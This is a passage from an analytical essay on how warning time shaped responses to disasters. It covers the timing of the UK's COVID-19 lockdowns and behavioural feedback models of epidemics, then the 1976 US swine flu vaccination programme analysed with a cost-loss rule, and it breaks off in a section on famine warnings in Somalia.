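The two results are compatible. Pei and colleagues shifted the timing of the whole change in behaviour, including voluntary changes. A comparison between counties mainly captures the effect of official measures, because people in counties without them were reading the same news and may already have been staying at home. Infections also cross county lines, so a county that acted late could benefit from neighbours that acted early. If the counties in most danger tended to act first, the comparison would also make early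 action look less useful than it was. The 2.4% is therefore a better estimate of what one local government could achieve by acting sooner than of what the whole country lost by waiting.

In simulations for other countries, the effect of acting earlier or later mostly follows the epidemic's doubling time, as *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility* found for Spain. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, cites a model of China in which acting five days early led to 40,991 cases and acting five days late led to 351,874. That is 8.6 times as many cases for a ten-day difference, or a doubling roughly every three days. Timing matters less when an epidemic is not growing quickly. *Estimating time-dependent contact* found no clear benefit from moving Ireland's second lockdown a week earlier, and people there had begun to reduce their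 contacts before it started.

### Objections to the modelling

The Inquiry's executive summary said that modelling "has established" the figure of 23,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* called the wording overconfident and found that it misdescribed the scenario. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, confirmed that they had moved both the lockdown and the advisory measures of 16 March a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that "established" was too definitive, but that the finding on timing stood because it rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

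Connah's letter gives too little weight to the scenario behind the figure of 23,000, which is an estimate of the lives saved if both the advice and the compulsory lockdown had started a week sooner. A rough calculation from the growth rates in Arnold and colleagues suggests that moving only the lockdown would have cut cases by a little over a third, about half the reduction they found for moving both. That would still have saved a great many lives, but much of the saving from moving both would have come from giving advice on 9 March, which required no new law.

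Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, argue that the model depends on assumptions nobody can test and mixes the effect of the law with that of voluntary caution, as Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Both criticisms are fair, but Heneghan and Jefferson are wrong to say that the work never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Knock and colleagues published it in *Science Translational Medicine*.

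The Johns Hopkins review raises the most awkward objection for anyone interested in warning time. Pei and colleagues assumed that people would have complied a week or two earlier as readily as they later did, but people might have been less frightened then and less willing. If compliance depends on fear, part of the delay was outside the government's control.

Another criticism is that the Inquiry did not weigh the costs of lockdowns. UnHerd (2025) points to studies by economists that put these costs far above any plausible benefit. That is an argument against any lockdown rather than for a later one. Arnold and colleagues estimated that locking down a week earlier would have brought cases down to the same level in 35 days instead of 69, so on their figures the delay increased both the costs and the deaths.

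None of these estimates covers the whole pandemic. The BBC notes that the Inquiry does not claim an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's eventual toll of 227,000 deaths. Knock and colleagues warned that locking down earlier could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures.

### A slope, and Europe's accidental experiment

Deaths rose faster the longer lockdown was delayed, and there was no date up to which waiting was safe. In the model by Knock and colleagues, locking down a week before 23 March would have saved 23,000 lives, while waiting a week longer would have led to 84,000 more deaths. Some other harms increase abruptly once a threshold is passed. For example, investigators can trace contacts only while there are few enough cases to follow up, and Britain passed that point by 12 March, when it stopped testing people with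 mild symptoms in the community.

The strictness of governments' rules also differed fairly sharply between countries where the epidemic took hold earlier and those where it did so later. Fuller, Hakim and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigation Policies and COVID-19–Associated Mortality*, compared 37 European countries at the same stage of their epidemics, the day when deaths reached 0.02 per 100,000 people, and scored the strictness of each country's rules on that day from 0 to 100. Britain reached that stage on 16 March with a score of 16.7, the lowest of all. Of the ten countries that reached it by 17 March, only Italy scored above 55, while 24 of the 27 that reached it later scored above 60.

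Most of these later-hit countries had probably not planned better than France or Belgium. Governments across Europe imposed restrictions at about the same time, in mid-March, regardless of how far their own outbreaks had progressed. Countries that the virus had reached a week or two later therefore acted at an earlier, safer stage. This is the best evidence for the threshold claim from the early months of the pandemic, because the extra time seems to have helped without extra preparation.

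Stricter measures also seem to have saved lives. Fuller and colleagues found that each additional point of strictness was associated with 0.55 fewer deaths per 100,000 by the end of June, after adjusting for the date, wealth, age, population density and hospital beds. From this they calculated that a score of 80 would have saved about 22,800 people in the UK. This figure is close to 23,000 only by coincidence, as the two calculations cover different areas and measures. The exact figure isn't very reliable, because the study covered only 37 countries and counts of early deaths were patchy, but the direction agrees with the simulations.

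### The later waves as repeat trials

In the autumn of 2020 the British governments faced the same decision as in March, but most of their excuses for delay no longer applied. Advisers had been predicting a second wave since early in the pandemic, and testing and data were much better. If lack of warning had been the main problem in March, the autumn response should have been much faster.

Knock and colleagues estimate that the reproduction number had risen above 1 in every region of England by mid-August. The government limited gatherings to six people on 14 September and introduced regional tiers of restrictions on 14 October, but in their model neither was enough to make the epidemic shrink. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, about 12 weeks after infections started to grow. This was almost exactly the interval between Wuhan's announcement and the first lockdown. Hallett called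 the repetition "inexcusable" and concluded that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened the November one or made it unnecessary.

Wales received advice on 5 October that it needed tighter restrictions but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week lockdown. Northern Ireland's divided ministers let restrictions lapse for a week in the middle of the wave, and cases rose by 25%. The Scottish government had much the same warning as the others, but it quickly used strict local measures when outbreaks appeared. Because of this response, cases grew more slowly and Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

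Alpha, a more transmissible variant, then emerged in Kent. Hallett considered such a variant entirely foreseeable. Nevertheless, none of the four governments abandoned its plans to relax the rules for Christmas until infections became critical, and another lockdown followed in January 2021.

Governments that wait for infections to reach a critical level before acting gain nothing from an earlier forecast. The outcome then depends on how fast the danger grows after they become alarmed. If a lockdown takes effect two weeks after the alarm, an epidemic growing by 21% a day will have become 14 times larger, while one growing by 6% a day will have only a little more than doubled. A late reaction that is adequate against a slow danger can therefore fail against a fast one, even when both give equally long notice.

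The governments had learned something by the spring of 2021, when the Delta variant emerged and they postponed their planned relaxations to give more people time to be vaccinated. This was an easier decision than those of 2020, because it meant extending restrictions for a few weeks rather than imposing them, and the vaccines offered a way out. But the governments had no detailed plan for Omicron when it arrived late that year, although advisers had repeatedly named a variant that could evade immunity as the biggest strategic risk. The UK recorded over 30,000 deaths of people with COVID-19 from that November to the following June. Hallett concluded that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as the variants before it.

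## The strong late reaction to COVID-19

Governments that locked down too late in March 2020 still did far more than many observers had expected, and Martin's threshold claim is based on that surprise. People who followed the outbreak closely in February correctly expected a slow and muddled response, but many of them also expected the virus to infect most of the population within months, which did not happen in most countries.

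### The forecasts that failed

Martin collected predictions that had turned out too gloomy by mid-2020. On 1 March the computer engineer Wei Dai predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that between 190 and 760 million people would eventually die. On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned governments not to expect China's success if they copied its policy only superficially. Two months later Germany and New Zealand had copied some of China's measures and suppressed their first outbreaks. British government modellers had predicted that London would run out of intensive care beds, but it did not. Lockdowns in Europe reduced R from about 3 or slightly higher to between 0.6 and 0.8.

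Dai's forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of its error came from overestimating how deadly the virus was, not from underestimating how people would react. Half the world was about 3.9 billion people, so Dai was assuming that the virus would kill 5% to 20% of those it infected. Early data had suggested that 10% to 20% of infected people would need hospital care, and Martin cites a later estimate of that share of 4.4%. If the virus had killed 1% of the people it infected, a common assumption in models, the same number of infections would have caused about 39 million deaths.

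Martin recognises this problem and relies more on predictions of how many people would be infected and which measures governments would impose. These are better evidence, although the pessimists were wrong mainly about how quickly the virus would spread. On 27 February the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 19% chance that it would spread to billions of people, and eventually it did.

Some experts erred in the opposite direction. The BBC reports that leading British advisers admitted overestimating their ability to control the virus. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said they had been wrong to think that restrictions short of a lockdown could produce a manageable wave over the summer. Martin's list includes only failed forecasts, so it can't show how common each kind of error was.

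### Doubts about whether people would obey

According to Martin, the behavioural scientists advising the British government were almost certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown. Officials did have such doubts, but the doubts may not have come from those scientists. On 12 March Chris Whitty told a press conference that people start with good intentions but that "enthusiasm at a certain point starts to flag". Officials repeatedly gave this "behavioural fatigue" as a reason to delay restrictions. The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'* reports that Robert West, a member of SPI-B, the group that advised the government on behaviour, later said that the term had not come from the group and had no scientific basis.

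Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, treats the episode as an example of poor accountability for advice, since the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had their own behavioural teams. The Behavioural Insights Team, which advises governments on how people behave, maintains that there was strong evidence that most people would comply with tough measures and keep complying, and cites an early review that found high compliance with quarantine. These accounts were given after the event by people with reputations to protect. A witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry blames a wider habit in government of treating the public as irrational and steering them with "nudges" instead of giving them reasons.

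Officials' low expectations of public compliance helped to delay the first lockdown. Compliance was higher than they had expected, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the "Stay At Home" campaign had been effective in maximising it. Whitty called a national lockdown the "very big new idea" of the pandemic, according to the BBC's *Between emergencies, you have to kind of elbow your way in*. It was a clear example of a strong late reaction, since the government adopted a drastic policy within weeks without ever having planned for it.

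### Sleepwalk bias

In 2016 the researcher Stefan Schubert had given the name "sleepwalk bias" to forecasters' general tendency to underestimate how strongly people will react to a coming disaster. He suggests that it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. A warning that disaster will follow unless people act may be right even if the disaster never comes, but it will then look like a failed prediction.

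The idea is broader than Martin's, because it covers years of careful preparation as well as last-minute panic. Schubert accepts that people may not react in time if a disaster arrives too fast, is hard to observe, or seems less pressing than other concerns. They may also fail if each party would rather leave the effort to someone else, or if the problem proves technically harder than it looked.

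Readers objected that it is just as easy to list disasters that people foresaw but did not prevent, such as the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. Establishing a bias would require a representative sample of past predictions. That seems right, and it applies equally to Martin's list. However, at least one forecast was made in advance. On 9 March 2020, an economist discussing sleepwalk bias with Schubert predicted that most rich countries would avoid high mortality, but only by taking drastic measures. They did take such measures, although the UK's death toll is hard to describe as low.

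The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa is another example. *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* (Manrubia and Zanette, 2022) notes that the outbreak caused far fewer cases than models had predicted. The models allowed for official containment measures but not for people changing their behaviour on their own.

### Why R stayed near 1

In the United States, R fell to about 1 in the spring of 2020 and then stayed near that level. In Britain, it fell further. Immunity can't explain such large falls so early. Antibody surveys cited by Martin suggested that only 6% to 7% of people in Britain had been infected by late July.

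Martin argues that fear worked like a thermostat. When deaths rise, people stay at home and governments impose restrictions. Each infected person then infects fewer others, so R drops below 1 and deaths fall some weeks later. As the danger recedes, people go out again and governments relax the rules, which pushes R back above 1 until rising deaths frighten people again. Martin adds that this can happen only if the danger unfolds over months and people can see how bad it currently is.

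Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, put this feedback into a standard epidemic model. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, their equations imply that

R = R₀ ÷ (1 + (d ÷ c)ᵏ)

Here R₀ is the initial reproduction number and d is the number of deaths per day. c is the value of d at which people have halved transmission, and k measures how sharply they react around that level.

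In one example, there are 10 million people, R₀ is 3, c is 50 deaths a day and k is 2. R is 2.4 at 25 deaths a day, so the epidemic grows quickly. R falls to 1.5 at 50 deaths a day and to 0.6 at 100, where the epidemic shrinks. R is 1 at about 71 deaths a day, and deaths can stay near that level for a long time even though most people have never been infected.

The feedback thus prevents explosive spread without ending the epidemic. At 71 deaths a day, a population of 10 million would lose about 26,000 people a year. If people tolerated twice as many deaths before changing their behaviour, daily deaths in the model would settle at twice that level.

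Delays make the balance less steady, because people who react to deaths are reacting to infections that happened weeks earlier. When Weitz and colleagues lengthened the average hospital stay before death from 7 to 28 days, the simulated epidemic swung more widely. If people also responded to total deaths so far, which can never fall, deaths declined quickly after the peak.

Real behaviour followed the simple model only loosely. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with phone-based data on people's movements in 17 US states. Under the model, people should have moved around least when deaths peaked, but in every state except New York and Washington they began going out more before then. A version of the model in which people tire of staying at home fits better, especially if masks and other precautions make each contact less risky. Whitty's worry about flagging enthusiasm may therefore have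 been partly justified, though not as a reason for delaying the first lockdown. People may also have been responding to case numbers, which peak before deaths do.

Manrubia and Zanette showed in a simulation that the pattern can arise without government action. Each simulated person takes fewer risks as infections rise and regains confidence after every exposure that does not lead to infection. The epidemic comes in successively smaller waves, and the average reproduction number (R) gets closer to 1 as the number of waves grows. They found a similar tendency in data from several countries up to March 2021.

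However, a long-run average R near 1 is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because any epidemic that lasts a year must average close to 1. If each infected person takes five days to infect others, an R of 1.2 sustained for a year would multiply the number of new infections about 600,000 times, and an R of 0.8 would wipe out almost any epidemic. The repeated reversals while most people were still susceptible are stronger evidence. Five weeks after an earlier update, Martin noted that R in the US had reached 1 for the third time, having gone above and below it.

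### Fear and legal orders

People's reaction as the risk from COVID-19 rose could have come from private caution, government orders or both. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to separate the two using phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by about 60% between the beginning of March and mid-April.

Businesses under stay-at-home orders lost many more customers than others, but the orders may not have caused the whole difference, because a bad local outbreak both frightens customers and prompts officials to issue orders. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses in the same commuting area on either side of a legal boundary. For example, Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, were under an order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf, in Iowa, were not. Customers stayed away on both sides, and legal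 orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in customer visits.

Fear seems to explain much of the rest. Visits started to fall before most orders took effect and fell further where more people had died. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade. When states and counties lifted their orders, visits recovered by only about 5%.

Goolsbee and Syverson's study may understate the effect of government orders. If the order in Illinois also alarmed people in Iowa, their caution would look voluntary in the comparison. Shopping is also only one kind of contact, and infections do not necessarily fall in proportion to visits. Goolsbee and Syverson cite work by Gupta and colleagues that attributes 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, although that work could not rule out that employment had begun to fall before the policies took effect.

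The law appears to have made more difference in England. Arnold and colleagues found that cases there kept growing under the advisory measures and shrank only after the lockdown. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* quotes a letter from the weekend before the lockdown, whose writer complained that shopping areas in London were busy and that people were not following the advice. According to the BBC (2023), Whitty thought people would not have followed the measures without a mandatory lockdown.

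Voluntary caution and advice can remove most of an epidemic's growth, but in England they were not enough to make cases fall. Martin similarly argues that if fear alone holds R near 1, a government that looks ahead can push it below 1 with a few extra measures.

### The same reaction to other viruses

Martin's claim that the reaction would have beaten a virus with an initial R of 1.5 to 2, but not one of 8, can be checked by assuming that "the same reaction" means the same proportional cut in transmission. Lowering R from 3 to 0.7, the middle of the European range, requires a 77% cut. Lowering it to about 1, as in the United States, requires 67%, and lowering it to 0.4, Martin's figure for Wuhan, requires 87%. Applying each cut to other starting values gives the following results.

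| Initial R | R after the US cut (67%) | R after the European cut (77%) | R after the Wuhan cut (87%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 1.87 | 1.07 |

European measures could have contained a virus with an initial R of up to about 4.3. With an initial R of 8, the epidemic would have kept growing until about 46% of people were immune, even if such a lockdown had been permanent. Even Wuhan's measures would have narrowly failed to contain it.

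The calculation wrongly assumes that people would have reacted in the same way. According to the BBC, Whitty said there would have been no mandatory lockdown in March 2020 if the transmission rate had been lower. A slower virus would have frightened people less, and they might have done just enough to keep it at a tolerable level.

The feedback model gives exactly this result. Deaths settle at

d = c × (R₀ − 1)^(1/k)

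With the values used above, that is about 35 deaths a day for an initial R of 1.5, 50 for an R of 2, and 132 for an R of 8. People never suppress the mild virus completely, because they relax too soon, and they take much greater precautions against the severe one. On this view, the outcome steadily worsens as the virus becomes more infectious, whereas Martin's example suggests an abrupt change.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. The model puts no limit on how far people can reduce contact, but they still have to eat, and some have to work in hospitals. Even the most intense fear can't reduce contact much further than Wuhan did.

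### What the reaction prevented

Governments have reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19 worldwide, but many went unrecorded. The World Health Organization estimates 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) in 2020 and 2021 alone. The Economist's model, which also covers later years, estimates roughly 18 to 34 million. Martin reported in 2020 that Metaculus forecasters and a group of forecasters with strong records consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths. That forecast fits the official count but was probably too low for the actual total.

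If nobody had changed their behaviour, a virus with an initial R of 3 would, in a standard model, have infected about 94% of people before dying out. In the UK, with some 67 million people, that would mean about 630,000 deaths if 1% of infections were fatal. Martin suggests that the rate might have reached 2% if hospitals had been unable to cope, which would double the number of deaths. The UK's actual toll over the whole pandemic was 227,000, so the reaction and the vaccines together seem to have prevented between about 400,000 and a million deaths there.

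Martin also cites an estimate from Imperial College London that lockdowns had saved 3 million lives across Europe by mid-2020. Weitz and colleagues object that the underlying analysis ignored voluntary changes in behaviour and so attributed some of their effect to official measures. This is a serious problem for judging lockdowns, but it matters less for the threshold claim, which requires only that somebody reacted strongly.

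Much of the lasting benefit depended on vaccines. Suppressing an epidemic only postpones most infections unless something changes in the meantime, such as the arrival of a vaccine. In the example with 71 deaths a day, if 1% of infected people die, about 7,100 people are infected daily, or roughly a quarter of the population in a year. After a few years at this rate, a large share of the deaths that the reaction had at first prevented would have happened anyway, although hospitals might have kept working throughout.

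In December 2020, less than nine months after its first lockdown, the UK became the first country to approve a vaccine and begin a vaccination programme. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in their first year of use. John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated only about 2.5 million up to 2024, partly because they assumed that the virus was less deadly. On either estimate, people who avoided infection in 2020 had a better chance of surviving it later. Fear held the epidemic back while scientists developed the vaccines that improved those chances.

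### Self-interest and caution for others

One reader of Martin's essay thought people had reacted only because isolating themselves was also a good way to protect themselves. On this account, they reached the same selfish conclusion at about the same time, once the virus was near enough to threaten them, rather than rallying to stop a common danger. That would also explain why most governments did so little in January and February, and it would mean one can't expect the same reaction to dangers that people can't escape individually.

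Goolsbee and Syverson's results give this objection some support. If private fear caused most of the fall in shopping trips, most of that fall came from people with a personal reason to stay away. People were much less reliable about taking precautions that mainly benefit others. In online surveys of more than 30,000 people in the UK, only 18% of those with symptoms reported isolating fully, although about 70% of people said they intended to. Money and practical difficulties caused part of this gap, so selfishness can't explain all of it.

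Game theory offers a more hopeful answer. The University of Warwick's *You don't need to be a saint to self-isolate* describes a model in which infected people get no health benefit from isolating. They still isolate if they care even slightly about others, such as when they value their own life as much as the lives of 100,000 strangers. This is because one infected person can start a long chain of infections, so a small sacrifice may prevent a great deal of harm.

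In the model, however, people need much more altruism to isolate when the outbreak is larger. People fear more for themselves as an epidemic grows, but the altruistic case for isolating gets weaker, so a reaction that depends on concern for others has to begin early.

Governments can compel people to act where self-interest is not enough. The COVID-19 lockdowns applied to young people who were in little danger themselves, and most of them complied. But some of the reaction was voluntary. In March 2020, many Americans stopped going to shops and restaurants before any government ordered them to. If people could not avoid a danger by staying at home, almost all of the reaction would have to come from governments.

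## Swine flu in 1976: acting fast on a warning that proved false

Governments sometimes react strongly before the public has much to fear. In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a strain of influenza that had made 13 soldiers ill at one army base. The pandemic never came. Governments that hesitated in early 2020 ran the opposite risk, of responding too late to a real pandemic. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next health secretary, reconstructs the 1976 decisions from files and interviews.

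### From four cases to a national programme

On 12 February 1976 the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in four recruits from Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom had died. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Almost nobody under 50 was likely to be immune.

By early March, investigators had found nine more cases at the base, none of them fatal. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, though *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by an official who headed a federal research institute at the time, puts the number at about 200. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that about 19,000 people lived at Fort Dix. Nobody found the virus spreading between people outside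 the base.

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures. They agreed that manufacturers should start making a vaccine. Companies grew it in hens' eggs, which they had to order within about two weeks to have enough vaccine before winter. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to people, but a reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered.

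The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo that treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision, to be made by the egg deadline. He called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. Five days earlier, most of the advisers had thought widespread swine flu unlikely, and no new evidence had appeared since.

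On 24 March, President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. He asked for objections and heard none. Alexander had not been invited, and one attendee later regretted not saying that injections should wait until the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, 41 days after the CDC had identified the virus.

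### How fast the government moved

Officials were not following an existing plan. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* notes that before 1976 American officials mostly planned for a pandemic only after a new virus had appeared, and Sencer warned in his memo that the programme had no precedent. Even so, Congress provided $135 million by mid-April, vaccine trials began within a week, and by late July manufacturers had made about 100 million doses in bulk.

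The programme then stalled because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine without cover. Congress was reluctant to help and reacted strongly only in early August, when people who had attended a veterans' convention in Pennsylvania began dying of an unknown disease. Laboratories ruled out swine flu within days, but by then a bill directing injury claims to the federal government was far along in Congress. Ford signed it on 12 August, less than two weeks after officials had drafted it.

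The law took effect on 1 October, and vaccinations began that day, 33 weeks after the CDC identified the virus. Officials had hoped to start in July. The deadly phase of the 1918 pandemic began in August, so a pandemic with the same timing would have turned deadly before anyone was vaccinated. Ford's quick decision shortened the response only slightly.

More than 40 million people received the vaccine in 11 weeks, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Very few were children, who had been the main spreaders of earlier pandemics. Trials had found that children needed two doses, and there wasn't enough suitable vaccine. If a pandemic had begun that autumn, most Americans would have been unprotected, though fear would presumably have brought more people to the clinics.

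In late November a health official in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal form of paralysis. Other cases followed, and a CDC survey of 11 states suggested that vaccination increased the risk. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. By January, investigators estimated that the vaccine caused about one case for every 105,000 people vaccinated and one death for every 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would have caused about 380 cases and 20 deaths. *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza Vaccination?* notes that most later studies of flu vaccines found no link to the syndrome, although some found a link for a vaccine used in the 2009 pandemic.

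### The cost-loss rule

The absence of a pandemic doesn't prove that the government was wrong to prepare for one. Forecasters use a simple rule for deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the disaster comes, and that it prevents a loss of L if the disaster does come. If the probability of disaster is p, inaction costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore the better choice when

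p > C ÷ L

An umbrella is worth carrying on a small chance of rain because it costs little trouble and prevents a soaking.

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published an economic analysis of the swine flu programme the day before the injections began. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody did anything to prevent it. They put the cost of vaccination at $1 a person, half for the vaccine and half for giving it, and used a 10% probability of an epidemic. Vaccinating 200 million people would then cost $200 million. If that prevented half of the $6 billion loss (an assumption made here for illustration), the threshold would be

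$200 million ÷ $3,000 million ≈ 6.7%

The government should vaccinate everyone if the probability is 10%, but not if it is 2%, the bottom of the advisers' range. The advisers' unspoken disagreement was therefore large enough to change the right decision. Ford's officials refused to give him a probability, so he could not compare it with the 6.7% threshold.

The threshold also depends on how many people accept the vaccine. Suppose the government buys 200 million doses but only a fifth of people get vaccinated, which is roughly what happened. It spends $100 million on vaccine and $20 million on injections. If each vaccination prevents the same loss as before, the programme prevents only $600 million of losses, and the threshold rises to 20%, the top of the advisers' range. Schoenbaum and colleagues similarly concluded that a programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worthwhile only if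 more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine.

The same rule applies to deaths. At the rate estimated in January, vaccinating 200 million people would kill about 100 of them. The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans, so preventing half the deaths in a similar pandemic would save 30,000 lives. On deaths alone, vaccination would have been justified if the chance of such a pandemic was above 1 in 300. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, which Sencer wrote with a colleague who had helped run the program, claims that the benefits would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis if the virus had spread. This calculation supports that claim. By December, however, ten months had passed without an outbreak, and even a very small risk was hard to defend.

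### Why waiting can be worth more than acting

Under the cost-loss rule, the only choice is to act now or never. In 1976 the government could have bought the vaccine and prepared the clinics, then vaccinated people only if the virus reappeared. The comparison below between vaccinating immediately and waiting uses the same figures and assumes that everyone accepts the vaccine.

| Policy | Net result if an epidemic comes (10%) | Net result if it does not (90%) | Average |
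|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate at once | +$2,800 million | −$200 million | +$100 million |
| Stockpile, then vaccinate in time | +$2,800 million | −$100 million | +$190 million |
| Stockpile, then vaccinate too late | −$200 million | −$100 million | −$110 million |

Waiting is worth an extra $90 million here because in nine cases out of ten the government never has to pay for the injections. In those cases, waiting also spares people any side effects, which the table leaves out. But if the delay reduces the losses that vaccination prevents by more than 30%, vaccinating at once is better. Once the remaining warning time is shorter than the response time, better evidence comes too late to affect this decision.

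Sencer opposed stockpiling the vaccine mainly because a pandemic could spread faster than the country could be vaccinated. At a meeting on 21 and 22 June, the CDC argued that vaccination would take two to three months, plus two weeks for immunity to develop, while a pandemic virus would spread widely in less than two months. Sabin, who had supported the programme in March, now favoured a stockpile. The virus had not reappeared, even in the southern hemisphere, where it was flu season. He proposed training local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area in a day or two. One state health commissioner later claimed that six weeks would have been enough to vaccinate his state.

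The programme's record gives some support to Sencer. In the busiest week that Neustadt and Fineberg report, clinics vaccinated 6.4 million people. At that pace, reaching every adult would have taken about 23 weeks. Demand was weak because there was no disease, so an emergency campaign would surely have gone faster, but it would have needed to be several times faster to finish in time. Alexander pointed out, however, that the virus might strike another country first, which would have given more warning than Sencer assumed, and that vaccination could still weaken later waves.

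The government did not need to settle this argument in March or even in June, because nobody could be vaccinated until manufacturers had made and bottled the vaccine. Putting off the decision to inject until then would not have delayed vaccinations, provided that preparations continued. Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that officials should have separated the decision to prepare from the decision to inject, and that seems right. Some state officials objected in June that the effort would lose momentum if plans changed. That is a real drawback of waiting, but a plan with a September decision date could have kept the clinics preparing.

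The insurance dispute forced the government to wait anyway, but the government did not use what it learned in that time. On 19 July Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, but most specialists thought it was becoming less likely every week.

By October the choice was harder. The vaccine was largely paid for, so only the $100 million cost of giving it remained, which lowers the threshold in the example to 3.3%. The flu season was close, and waiting longer could have led to deaths. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist who advised the government, still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. His position is easier to defend for October than for March, if the odds of a pandemic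 were still above a few per cent.

### What voters reward

The cost-loss rule weighs costs and losses to the whole country, but elected officials also have to think about credit and blame. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used US data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns to estimate that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. This estimate comes from past spending rather than an experiment, and places that spent more on preparedness may have differed in other ways that affected damage. Even if the estimate is five times too high, a dollar spent on preparedness would still prevent about $3 of damage.

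An official who wants to be re-elected may therefore require much stronger evidence before acting than is best for the public. Suppose that voters blame the official for the full cost of vaccination but give credit for only a quarter of the losses it prevents. In the example above, the official would then act only if the chance of a pandemic were at least about 27%, instead of 6.7%, and so would not act on a 10% chance.

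Ford's officials nevertheless acted. Advisers had warned Ford that he could not win politically, since people would complain of sore arms if there was no pandemic and say he had done too little if there was one. But Mathews thought the government could not tell voters after a pandemic that it had failed to act because the chance was only 2% or 5%. Another official warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Sencer's memo was also likely to leak if Ford rejected it. The lack of reward for preparedness probably discourages routine spending, which few people notice, more than it discourages action on a specific public warning. A government can therefore neglect a danger for years and then overreact when experts identify it.

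Better information might reduce neglect of disaster preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a study suggesting that people oppose such spending because they lack information rather than experience with disasters.

Acting early on a false alarm can also make the next warning less effective, as may happen with tornadoes. Neustadt and Fineberg feared that people would dismiss the CDC's next proposals as more false alarms. Sencer lost his job in February 1977. An official can limit this damage by saying in advance what would start the injections, such as a second outbreak of a given size, and what would call them off. Then, if no outbreak comes, leaving the vaccine in storage is part of the plan. Ford set no such condition in March, and when he stopped the programme in December, the press called it a fiasco.

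## Famine in Somalia: months of warning in 2011, 2017 and 2022

Aid donors who receive a famine warning face much the same choice as Ford did in 1976, since they may pay to prevent a disaster that never comes. They have faced it repeatedly in Somalia, where farmers and herders depend on two rainy seasons, the *gu* from April to June and the *deyr* from October to December. When both fail in a row, analysts can see a famine developing for most of a year. The droughts of 2011, 2017 and 2022 all came with months of warning, but only the first led to a declared famine.

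### Eleven months of warnings

In 2010, a United Nations unit and the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) were both monitoring Somalia. *2011 famine in South Somalia*, by Nur, Busili and colleagues, lists their warnings. In August 2010, after a good harvest, both groups said that the next rains, the *deyr*, would probably be poor because of La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific. Those rains failed. On 15 March 2011, FEWS NET predicted "localised famine conditions" in the south in the worst case, according to the nutrition network ENN. The *gu* rains then failed too, and on 20 July the United Nations declared famine in two areas. By then the two groups had issued 78 bulletins and given more than 50 briefings, according to *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012).

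Donors had given $309 million to the UN's 2011 appeal for Somalia by the day of the famine declaration. A month later the total was $625 million, so they gave slightly more in those four weeks than in the previous seven months. Aid agencies had not asked for more before the declaration, because they thought donors would refuse.
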